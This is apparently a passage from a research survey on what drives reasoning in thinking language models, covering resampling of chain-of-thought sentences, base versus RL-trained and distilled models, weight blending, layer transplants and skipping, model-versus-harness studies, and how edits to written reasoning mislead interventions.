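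Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Thought Anchors* by letting the model finish. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard MATH problems. For each sentence in a solution, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model could replace it. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers from the two sets.

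In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of reaching the correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. It calculated 419,430, which needs 19 bits, then identified the conflict with 20 and eventually explained it. Forcing an answer straight after sentence 13 doesn't show that sentence's importance at all, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

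The two methods also rank types of sentence differently. With forced answers, calculations matter most. When the model can continue, sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step matter more, because once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the calculations the plan requires. The words of the thinking text therefore both store results and determine which results the model computes next.

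Bogdan and colleagues found supporting evidence in the network's attention heads. Some heads, mostly in later layers, focus on a few earlier sentences, which tend to be plans, doubts and checks. Disabling those heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones. But the correlation between the attention a sentence received from these heads and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22, and the main analyses cover just 20 solutions.

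Planning may also matter less outside mathematics. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated the resampling in a five-day project on invented criminal cases, using the 18 cases where the model's verdict varied most. The sentences that changed the verdict were mostly recalled facts of the case. This is plausible, since weighing evidence requires less planning.

### Mumbling or reasoning

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes the dispute over what these findings mean. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that a thinking model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the thinking text to people mumbling to jog their memory. He thinks almost any words can work if they trigger a useful memory, although words connected with the problem may work better.

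Kambhampati and colleagues put the idea more formally. For a task $T$, there may be some additional text $A$ that makes the model more likely to solve it:

$$P(\text{model solves } T \mid T + A) > P(\text{model solves } T \mid T)$$

On this view, training teaches the model to write $A$ for itself. This training typically rewards only the final answer, so $A$ need not make sense to a reader. Kambhampati also argues that describing real reasoning step by step would be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

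He accepts that the models solve hard problems. The position paper allows that some of the text may read as valid reasoning, but it argues that this may be accidental, so users shouldn't trust an answer just because the working looks sensible. The paper explicitly exempts from this criticism studies of how the text helps the model, such as *Thought Anchors*.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, rejects this picture. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine. His example is an OpenAI model's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. He said that people can read the model's chain of thought and that the model, like a human reasoner, didn't need proof-checking software. He dismissed the critical papers of the previous summer as scientific only in "big, big air quotes". He said that Apple's 2025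 finding that reasoning models collapse on some puzzles was wrong, and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do.

The unit distance result is strong evidence that a model can do more than look up answers, since there was no solution to look up. It is weaker evidence about the role of the text. OpenAI published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help, instead of the original working. Even the original would show only that the text reads like reasoning. Finding out whether the model depended on the text would take the kind of intervention researchers have carried out on open models. Bubeck's point about obsolete models also doesn't rebut the maze experiments, which concern what training can produce, not how capable the latest systems are.

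Kambhampati's account fits the swapped records well but has trouble with the shuffled ones. If the words only helped the model retrieve what it learned in training, their order should have mattered much less than it did. He could reply that a well-ordered argument is a better prompt for a model trained on well-ordered arguments. That is possible, but it brings his account close to the view that the model uses the argument. The cup problem shows the difficulty more clearly. Retrieval could explain each row, because exchanging two letters is a familiar operation that a model might well retrieve from its training. But the fortieth row depends on exactly what the thirty-ninth contains, and a row that was merely similar would lead to the wrong answer.

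## What training adds when the loop stays the same

Writing down each row of cups helps only if the network has learned to write rows it can use, and the decoding loop can't provide that skill. A base model, which has only been pretrained, runs in the same loop as the thinking model developers make from it. If both are allowed equally long answers, any difference between them must come from the weights.

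In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave base and thinking models up to 2,048 tokens per problem. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61% as a base model, 96% after reinforcement learning and 97.5% after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues then tried to reproduce these gains without changing the base model's weights.

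### Steering a base model

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while a model runs. The researchers used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each thinking model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to write the token the thinking model would. They added the vectors about 37% of the way through the layers, around layer 24 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B.

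The resulting hybrid runs both models at every token. If their predictions agree, it writes that token. If they disagree, the thinking model's internal vectors determine which kind of step is due, and the base model chooses the token with the matching vector added. The share of the gap that the hybrid recovers is

$$\frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

The table covers three thinking models made from Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the accuracy of the base model, the hybrid and the thinking model in percent, then the share recovered.

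| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 69.5, 95.5, 97.2 (94%) | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 (60%) |
| distillation (R1-Distill) | 69.4, 78.4, 97.6 (32%) | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 (15%) |
| worked examples, then reinforcement learning (QwQ) | 69.7, 77.9, 97.9 (29%) | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 (14%) |

The hybrids recovered 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning alone, across four model sizes and three tests. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but that figure fits its results only if the average includes QwQ. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. Small models and easy problems also raise the 76% figure a lot. For the 7B and 32B models on the two sets of MATH problems, the hybrids recovered between 49% and 60% of the gap.

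Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. In the two models they checked, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while steering towards a random kind of step recovered 20 to 28% and random vectors of the same length made the base model worse.

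However, the hybrid relies heavily on the thinking model. It steers only 5 to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs, but the thinking model processes every token and identifies where the base model is about to do something different. Without that guidance, the base model would have no signal for when to check a result. This is consistent with the paper's claim, but nobody has yet turned a base model into a thinking model with a handful of vectors alone.

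The second half of the conclusion is less secure. Distilled models imitate another model's writing, so some of their differences from the base model may be stylistic, and a few steering vectors may be too crude to capture the rest. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that vectors can control backtracking and expressions of uncertainty in R1-distilled models themselves. The low recovery could mean that the base models lack these behaviours or that the method failed to find them.

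The researchers took the 37% depth from earlier work and did not compare it with others, so the experiment does not show that reasoning happens there. It does count against one version of the late-layer view, because every layer of the steered base model keeps its original weights. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning on school mathematics therefore does not require retraining the late layers. This agrees with Nepal and colleagues' finding that later training does not change which of a model's layers are critical.

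### New ability or better reliability

If reinforcement learning mostly improves the use of existing abilities, a base model should solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

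| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 5 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model can still solve both problems, so it overtakes the trained model by the fifth attempt.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at both small and large $k$. The steering experiments used a very different method and showed the same split between reinforcement learning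 and distillation, which makes both results more convincing.

When $k$ is large, the base model may solve some problems by lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working on problems it rarely solved. On the 2024 AIME, they found valid reasoning for five of six such problems, leaving out one unclear case. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess would have to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing probably inflates the base model's score on some mathematics tests, but it doesn't explain the overall result.

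A more serious difficulty is that when a solution is long, greater reliability at each step can let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct choices in a row. A base model that gets each choice right 70% of the time solves the problem about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises that figure to 97%, the model succeeds in 54% of attempts. With 100 choices, the trained model still succeeds about once in 20 attempts, but the base model would need around $3 \times 10^{15}$. The trained model has learned no new kind of step, yet it can solve a problem that the base model will never solve in practice. Because the decoding loop makes such long solutions possible, small improvements in each step can greatly increase what a thinking model is able to solve.

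What reinforcement learning can add also depends on the problems in its training set. GRPO, the method behind most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one answer in four is correct, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are wrong, the rewards are identical and every $A_i$ is set to zero, so training on problems the model never solves does not improve it.

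Several later papers emphasize the choice of training problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* reports that two 3-billion-parameter models did better on hard problems about linked equations after training on a mixture of problems than after training on the hard ones alone. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that more training or better exploration might change the result. Their models date from early 2025 and were small by current standards, so the crossover is better evidence about those training runs than about reinforcement learning in general.

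### Blending two sets of weights

Another way to study what training adds is to put it in gradually. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, blended two finished versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers without a separate thinking text (Instruct) and one that thinks first (Thinking). They computed every weight as

$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{thinking}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}$$

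The table gives results on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 64 attempts per problem. The last column is the share of answers containing the marker that ends the thinking text.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Answers with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 59.6% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 100% |
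| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4% | 22,813 | 99.9% |

Explicit thinking goes from almost absent to universal between $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.6$. The same change happened in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but at higher values of $\lambda$. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) also found that as one mixes in more of a thinking model, accuracy and output length change slowly at first and then much faster.

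Part of this abruptness comes from counting a single token. In a sample answer at $\lambda = 0.4$, the model deliberates much as the Thinking model does but then writes a tool-call marker instead of the closing marker, so the count excludes it. A small change in the weights can move the right marker from second most likely to most likely, and the decoding loop then writes it almost every time. Accuracy rises more evenly, by 9 points up to $\lambda = 0.4$, 15 points during the transition and about 9 more up to $\lambda = 0.8$.

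Wu and colleagues also blended only some parts of the network at $\lambda = 0.8$. When the MLPs kept their Instruct weights, the share of answers with the marker fell from 99.95% to 0.68%. When the attention layers kept theirs, the marker remained but accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the MLPs make the model think in steps, while attention provides the knowledge it needs to think correctly.

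In *GRIP*, Wu and Lin (2026) found an even stronger asymmetry in the same pair of models. They varied one type of weight from Instruct to Thinking and held everything else halfway between the two. Varying the MLPs raised average accuracy on five tests from 61% to 78% and increased output length by 178%. Varying attention kept accuracy between 69% and 72%, so they call attention "largely inert". The AIME result suggests this is an overstatement, since attention accounted for 9 points there. Attention may matter more on hard problems, or only once the MLPs are close to their Thinking versions. MLPs also hold most of a layer's weights, so swapping them replaces more of the network.

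### Which layers carry the difference

Wu and colleagues repeated the blend with only some of the 36 layers and left the rest as they were in Instruct.

| Layers blended | Accuracy | Answers with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.6% | 0% |
| 0 to 11 | 42.5% | 0% |
| 12 to 23 | 54.7% | 10.6% |
| 24 to 35 | 51.4% | 31.2% |
| 0 to 23 | 59.1% | 48.1% |
| 12 to 35 | 69.5% | 100% |
| all | 80.5% | 99.95% |

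They conclude that the thinking pattern is mainly in the middle and late layers. The late third did most to produce the marker, but the middle third did more for accuracy, which fits the idea that late layers have more to do with how the model expresses its reasoning. Neither did much alone, though. The separate effects of the three thirds add up to 9 points, but blending all three gained 34. The early third lowered accuracy by itself but added 11 points once the other two were in place. Because training adjusted the layers to work together, the improvement can't be divided among the thirds.

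Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same question by transplanting layers without blending their weights. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, they compared a base model with its reasoning-trained version and identified the layers whose internal representations had changed most relative to the rest of the network. They then copied those layers into an instruction-tuned model of the same design without further training. Across six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points on 87 MATH problems, 4.2 on the 2024 AIME and 5.1 on the 2025 AIME. Transplanting equally large blocks of layers that did not overlap the chosen ones lowered accuracy on average.

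In Llama-3.1-8B, the region was layers 15 to 22 of 32, which includes the two layers that Nepal and colleagues found most damaging to mathematics when removed. But a transplant there left the model's AIME score near zero, and the altered models generally still behaved much more like the recipients than the donors. The size of the weight changes in each layer did not identify the region, since the changes were spread across the model's layers.

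The region may not be specific to reasoning, either. Lee and colleagues applied the same method to a medical version of Llama and identified layers 13 to 18, which overlap the reasoning region. Copying those layers into the instruction-tuned model raised its score on medical questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Replacing the same layers in the medical model with ordinary ones did no measurable harm. So a set of layers can be enough to transfer some of a skill without being necessary to the model that supplied them. Many kinds of training may leave changes in these middle layers that another model can use.

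Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* that middle and late layers do different jobs. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on long worked solutions, making separate versions that think in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. The training changed layers 13 to 22 of 36 in similar ways for all six languages, while its changes to the early and late layers differed by language.

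Copying layers 13 to 22 from the English version into the French one raised its average on five tests in French from 72.4% to 74.7%, and it still thought in French. A model trained on the same French questions but thinking in English scored 75.0%. Copying layers above 22 made the model drift into English. Copying the middle layers from the German or Chinese version instead did not help, so the gain came from something particular to the English version.

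This is good evidence that the middle layers do part of the reasoning regardless of the language of the thinking text, and that later layers largely determine that language. The gain is small because both models could already think at length, so the swap measures one thinking model's advantage over another, not the whole effect of training.

### Weights against text and harness

Qwen2.5-32B scored 54 points higher on GSM8K when it wrote out its working, and GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning was kept. People who say that the text or the harness matters more than the weights rely on comparisons like these, which hold the weights fixed. Both networks had already learned to write useful working, so the comparisons measure how much a trained network loses when it can't use that working.

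Changing the weights while keeping the loop fixed produces effects of similar size. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH500 by 35 points within the same token limit. The blend at $\lambda = 0.6$ is stronger evidence, because it scored 24 points higher on the AIME than the Instruct model while writing fewer tokens (12,681 against 15,097). The extra accuracy can't have come from extra text, so it must have come from a change in what the model wrote, which only the weights could have caused.

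Lee and colleagues tested whether longer output helps by itself. Whenever any of five unmodified models stopped early, they appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. On the 87 MATH problems, the transplant beat this forced thinking in three models, and a moderate amount of forced thinking beat the transplant in the other two. On both AIME tests, the transplant did better in four of the five models, and the fifth scored close to zero with either method. More passes through the loop sometimes help by themselves, but the model also has to be able to use them well.

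Which factor looks larger depends on where the comparison starts, just as a harness can make the difference for a weak model on a task that a strong one does unaided. In the extreme case, a network with random weights would make predictions unrelated to the problem. If it spread its probability evenly over the 201,088 tokens in the gpt-oss vocabulary, the chance of writing a particular 20-token solution would be about 1 in $10^{106}$. In practice, a harness that checked and retried would never find a correct attempt. Yue and colleagues also note that random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution, but only after an impossibly large number of attempts.

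Reinforcement learning couldn't fix such a network either. All its answers would be wrong, so every $A_i$ would be zero. Pretraining has to make correct answers likely enough that the model produces some for reinforcement learning to reward. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to versions of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining. Even some early versions improved, but on MATH problems reinforcement learning alone always did worse than training on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Adding mathematical text to the pretraining data substantially narrowed that gap, with no change to the loop.

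## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Changing the weights, the thinking text or the harness can each move a score by tens of points, so it is tempting to divide a model's success among them. The division breaks down when the parts depend on one another. Take an invented model that developers test with and without thinking text, before and after they train it to reason ("untrained" here means before that training):

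| | Without thinking text | With thinking text |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | 10 | 20 |
| Trained weights | 25 | 80 |

The score rises by 70 points from the worst combination to the best. If the developers add the thinking text first, it raises the score by 10 points and training then raises it by 60. If they train first, training raises the score by 15 points and the thinking text then raises it by 55. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the two orders and gives the thinking text 32.5 points and training 37.5. This average favors neither order, but no comparison in the table shows a gain of 32.5 points.

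The interaction does not depend on the order:

$$(80 - 25) - (20 - 10) = 45$$

So 45 of the 70 points appear only when the model has both the training and the thinking text, and no experiment could assign them to either alone. But an experiment can show what happens when one part changes and the rest stay the same, and four such experiments would help separate the explanations. The table lists the expected result of each experiment if a single view were the main explanation.

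| Experiment | Late layers | Middle layers | Decoding loop | Agent harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip layers in one phase | skipping late layers during thinking does most harm | skipping middle layers during thinking does most harm | harm during thinking grows with the length of the text | checks and retries repair much of the harm |
| Fix or regenerate the text | skipping late layers does harm only if the text is regenerated | skipping middle layers does harm even with fixed text | most harm from any layer requires regenerated text | no clear prediction |
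| Match total computation | extra passes through late layers help most | extra passes through middle layers help most | more tokens in one chain help most | more calls, with tools and checks, help most |
| Cross models and harnesses | scores mainly follow the model | scores mainly follow the model | harnesses matter when they delete or keep the working | scores mainly follow the harness |

### Skipping layers in one phase

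A researcher could skip the last third of the layers while the model writes its thinking text but not while it writes the answer, then do the reverse, and repeat both tests with the middle third. If a group of layers matters only for stating a result, skipping it during thinking should do little harm as long as the model can still write readable text.

Kang, Song and Kim (2025), in *LiteStage*, come closest to this. They fine-tuned two small models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, to answer multiple-choice questions in three stages: recalling facts, analysing the options and stating the answer. They then skipped layers in one stage at a time. Skipping did the least harm during recall and the most during the answer, even though the answer was only seven tokens long and the analysis was 150 to 250. Skipping layers in every stage did about as much harm as skipping them in the answer stage alone.

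This result fits none of the predictions about thinking, but the questions were mostly about everyday knowledge and needed little reasoning. A model with a damaged answer stage can also fail just by not naming an option. The study chose layers by how little each one changed its input, so it doesn't compare late layers with middle ones.

Kang, Song and Kim also tested Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode. Skipping three layers at every token cut its accuracy on a programming test from 34.8% to zero. When the model ran all its layers at intervals and skipped three the rest of the time, accuracy recovered to 25.5%. The full passes may have corrected earlier mistakes, or the model may have done better only because fewer tokens were produced with layers missing. Either way, a test that skips layers at every token can make them look more necessary than they are.

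He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, skipped about the last third of the layers while a model read its prompt, but used every layer while it wrote its reply. They still ran the last token of the prompt through every layer, because the model uses it to predict the first token of the reply. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 79.7% to 77.3%. A standard pruning method that removed a quarter of the layers during both reading and writing reduced it to 0.4%.

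This agrees with the finding that late layers leave little for later tokens to use, and extends it from changes in vectors to final scores. But the model writes both the thinking text and the answer, so the experiment can't show which of them needs the late layers. When the skipped layers are restored, they have to attend to tokens they never processed. He, Fu and colleagues solved this problem by computing the missing attention data from the stream that had bypassed each layer, and an experiment on thinking text could do the same.

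*PDTrim* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that pruning does more harm while the model reads the prompt than while it writes. It argues that damage during reading affects the stored vectors of every prompt token, which the model then uses repeatedly, whereas damage to one writing step affects only that token and what follows. The two claims may be about different layers, since later tokens use much more of what early layers store than of what late layers store. The argument also applies to the reasoning a thinking model writes, because after 20,000 tokens nearly everything the model looks back at is its own text.

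The experiments also need to define where thinking ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step well before the marker that closes the thinking text. Stopping at that step shortened the working by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. Skipping layers after that step should do little harm on any of the four views, so a test that treats all the thinking text as one phase would dilute the effect it measures.

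### Fixing the text or regenerating it

Skipping a layer during thinking can make the answer wrong by changing the vectors that later tokens attend to, or by changing the words the model writes. To separate these effects, a researcher could have an intact network and a network with skipped layers each write a thinking text. Each network would then process both texts, with all layers restored for the answer.

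Suppose an intact network scores 80 after reading its own text. It scores 76 if its late layers are skipped only while it reads that text, 35 if it is intact but reads text written with those layers skipped, and 30 if they are skipped during both writing and reading. These invented scores would mean that the late layers matter because they help to choose words, and hardly at all because of the results they leave for later tokens to attend to. If skipping the middle layers during reading cut the score from 80 to 40, later tokens must have been using results from those layers that the words did not supply. Researchers should report all four scores, because the effects on writing and reading can interact, as training and thinking text did in the first example.

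The layer-skipping tests of Csordás and colleagues cover part of the fixed-text half, but they did not score final answers.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, studied pruning separately with fixed text and with changing text. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a solution while the researchers replaced one layer at a time with a pruned version and measured the immediate effect. The intact model supplied the context at every step, so pruning could not change the text. For most layers, the direction of the residual stream barely changed, but the probabilities computed from it changed much more. The researchers attribute this to the softmax function, which can turn small differences in scores into large differences in probability.

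Pruning did severe damage when models had to write their own text. Removing eight MLPs from Mistral-7B lowered its average on five multiple-choice tests from 69% to 64%, but its GSM8K score fell from 48% to zero. A loss of reasoning alone can't explain that contrast. In a sample from Qwen with eight MLPs removed, the solution quickly turns into a string of repeated words, so the model had lost much of its ability to write. Shrestha and colleagues showed, using sums that need only one token, that pruning can also damage the calculation itself.

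None of these studies gave a damaged model's text to an intact copy of the same model. Ballon and colleagues gave weaker models' reasoning to stronger models, but those models differed in all their weights, not just in a few skipped layers.

Regenerated text also has to be sampled many times. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined 560 questions that a pruned model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. With ten random samples per question, the model produced the right answer for 30% of them. Across five repetitions, the figure was 31.4%, compared with 19.5% for the questions that the unpruned model had missed. Pruning had often lowered the right answer's rank without eliminating it. In such a case, a single run would record a complete failure, although the damaged layer may only have tipped a close choice the wrong way.

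### Matching the computation

A model that writes more tokens also does more computation, and so does a model with more layers or a harness that calls the model more often. To compare them fairly, each should get the same budget. With $L$ layer passes per token, $T$ tokens per call and $k$ calls, the total is roughly

$$C \approx L \times T \times k$$

A 36-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 360,000 layer passes. The table shows four ways to spend four times as much.

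| Extra computation | Layer passes per token | Tokens per call | Calls | Longest possible chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more layers | 144 | 10,000 | 1 | 1,440,000 |
| more tokens | 36 | 40,000 | 1 | 1,440,000 |
| independent calls | 36 | 10,000 | 4 | 360,000 |
| calls that keep earlier working | 36 | 10,000 | 4 | 1,440,000 |

Independent calls use as much computation as extra layers or tokens but don't lengthen the longest chain of serial steps. If four independent attempts and a majority vote did as well as one long attempt, the gain would come from total computation rather than serial steps. More layers and more tokens allow equally long chains, so any difference in performance between them would have to come from something else, such as how much information passes from one step to the next. The formula ignores the extra computation that attention needs as the text grows and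 that each call needs to reread the conversation, so a real experiment would have to measure the computation used.

Wang and colleagues varied three of these quantities in their pruning study. They removed up to three of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, gave the model between 512 and 8,192 thinking tokens, and took between 1 and 32 samples per problem. The model still improved with more thinking tokens when one layer was missing, but with two or three missing, its accuracy was much lower and mostly stayed flat. Taking more samples helped the pruned models somewhat but did not close the gap. Retraining did not restore the benefit of longer thinking.

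These results show that extra tokens can't make up for layers that a model was trained to rely on. They don't show how a developer should divide computation between layers and tokens, because the settings compared used different amounts of it. Removing two layers saves less than 6% of the computation per token, which would allow about 6% more text, but each step in the study doubled the text. A fair test would also train every network at the depth it will use. The looped Qwen3 models of Zhao, Xu and colleagues meet that condition for layers and tokens, but the comparisons between them didn't use equal computation either. Neither study includes a harness that carries work from one call to the next.

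### Crossing models with harnesses

To separate models from harnesses, researchers need to run every model in every harness, several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this with five open-weight models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks. They repeated every combination three times, which made 8,025 runs. They wrote the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

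$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$ are the separate effects of the model and the harness, $\gamma_{mh}$ is their interaction, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the variation between runs. Squaring and adding up each term gives its share of the total variation. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and variation between runs for 18%.

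In the invented two-by-two example, with the weights as the model and the thinking text as the harness, the formula gives 47% of the variation to the weights, 36% to the thinking text and 17% to the interaction, even though 45 of the 70 points depended on having both. An interaction that accounts for 12% of the variation can therefore matter a great deal for a particular combination of model and harness.

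The shares also depend partly on how different the models in the study are. On tasks that required finding facts in long patient histories, switching models changed the scores more than switching harnesses did when all five models were included, but less when only three were.

The harnesses differed mainly in how often they produced an answer. In eight of ten comparisons, scores on questions that every harness answered differed by only 2 to 6 points, while answer rates differed by up to 54 points. This is what we would expect if harnesses mostly affect whether an agent delivers its work. Wang, Zhao and Ding also built a harness whose parts they could switch off one by one. With the planning tool off, GPT-OSS-120B stopped browser tasks after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, and its score fell from 18% to about zero. However, the study did not vary the thinking text or its length, so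 it can't separate the harness's own effect from the effect of the extra passes it causes.

Public leaderboards can't replace a crossed design. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the particular pair. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness, so the analysis could hardly separate the effects of model and harness. Among 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, but the harness's share could still plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The pair's share also includes ordinary variation between runs, because most pairs ran only once.

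An interaction between model and harness can appear on one scale and not on another. Bulut measures ability in log-odds. On that scale, a harness that raises one model from 10% to 25% and another from 50% to 75% helps both equally, because it triples each model's odds of success. In percentage points, it appears to help the stronger model more (25 points against 15). Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

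Two other crossed studies show how much the effect of a harness can vary. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), GLM-5.1's scores in four harnesses were within 0.9 points of each other, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. Claude's gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong models don't need their own harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on banking rules. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy. Across all the models, the test for an interaction between model and harness was only suggestive ($p = 0.07$) with 156 cases per combination, so a convincing test needs more cases than most studies have used.

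### How interventions can mislead

Retraining a damaged network can help show how much of the harm comes from giving the remaining layers unfamiliar input. Shrestha and colleagues retrained a pruned Llama model on GSM8K solutions written by the intact model. Its score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Much of the initial loss may therefore have come from layers that had not adapted to the change. But the remaining layers may also have learned to do what the missing ones did, and the recovered score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Brief skipping, random layers as a control and retraining have different weaknesses, so a result that holds under all three would be much more convincing.

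The logit lens often misses results stored in earlier layers, so it is biased towards the late ones. The probabilities that He, Sun and colleagues computed at intermediate layers have the same problem. A researcher who used the lens to choose which layers to skip would tend to miss the layers where a result first appeared.

Experiments on the thinking text have a similar problem with unfamiliar input. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), simple classifiers that used only a model's internal vectors could distinguish the model's own reasoning from a rephrased version with up to 99.6% accuracy. So the models represent the two differently, though this doesn't prove they use them differently.

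*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) provides evidence about whether a model uses its written reasoning steps. When researchers interrupted a model as it wrote, its accuracy was 14% after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% at the end, so the answer took shape gradually. When the model received a finished solution, it mainly copied the stated answer and gave the steps little attention. Editing a finished solution may therefore make the steps look useless, even though the model needed them when it was writing.

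In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (Brown University, 2026) found that editing the model's written reasoning can change how it computes its answer. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step, as in 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541. When they changed a digit in one step, for example from 511 to 611, the next number changed to match only 39% of the time on average. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model mostly ignores its own working.

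The researchers suspected that the model was detecting the error and working around it. When they let it continue writing, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 solutions they read. They also made the change directly inside the network at different depths. It mostly carried through to the next number when they made it at layers 5 to 19 of 24, but not earlier or later. They suggest that the model has time to adjust after an early change, and has already settled on an answer by the time of a late one.

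The researchers' best test froze the model's attention. With normal attention, editing a number at one step changed the next number 21% of the time. The researchers then forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from other, unedited sums, so it could not retrieve the right value from elsewhere. The edited number changed the result 73% of the time. With attention patterns recorded from edited sums, the figure was only 15%. Freezing attention is an unusual intervention, but it was equally unusual in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference between 73% and 15%.

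The model therefore seems to rely on that step in ordinary use and to stop relying on it when the text looks wrong. Adding three-digit numbers is easy enough that the model can often find the sum another way, and the effect may be smaller on problems where it has no alternative. Still, studies that insert errors may considerably underestimate how much a model depends on its text. For comparison, a researcher could study errors that a model makes by itself. They could collect many solutions to the same problem, pick out pairs that first differ in a single number, and count how often the later steps use the wrong number. This method requires no editing, but the problems on which a model makes mistakes are also likely to be ones it finds hard.
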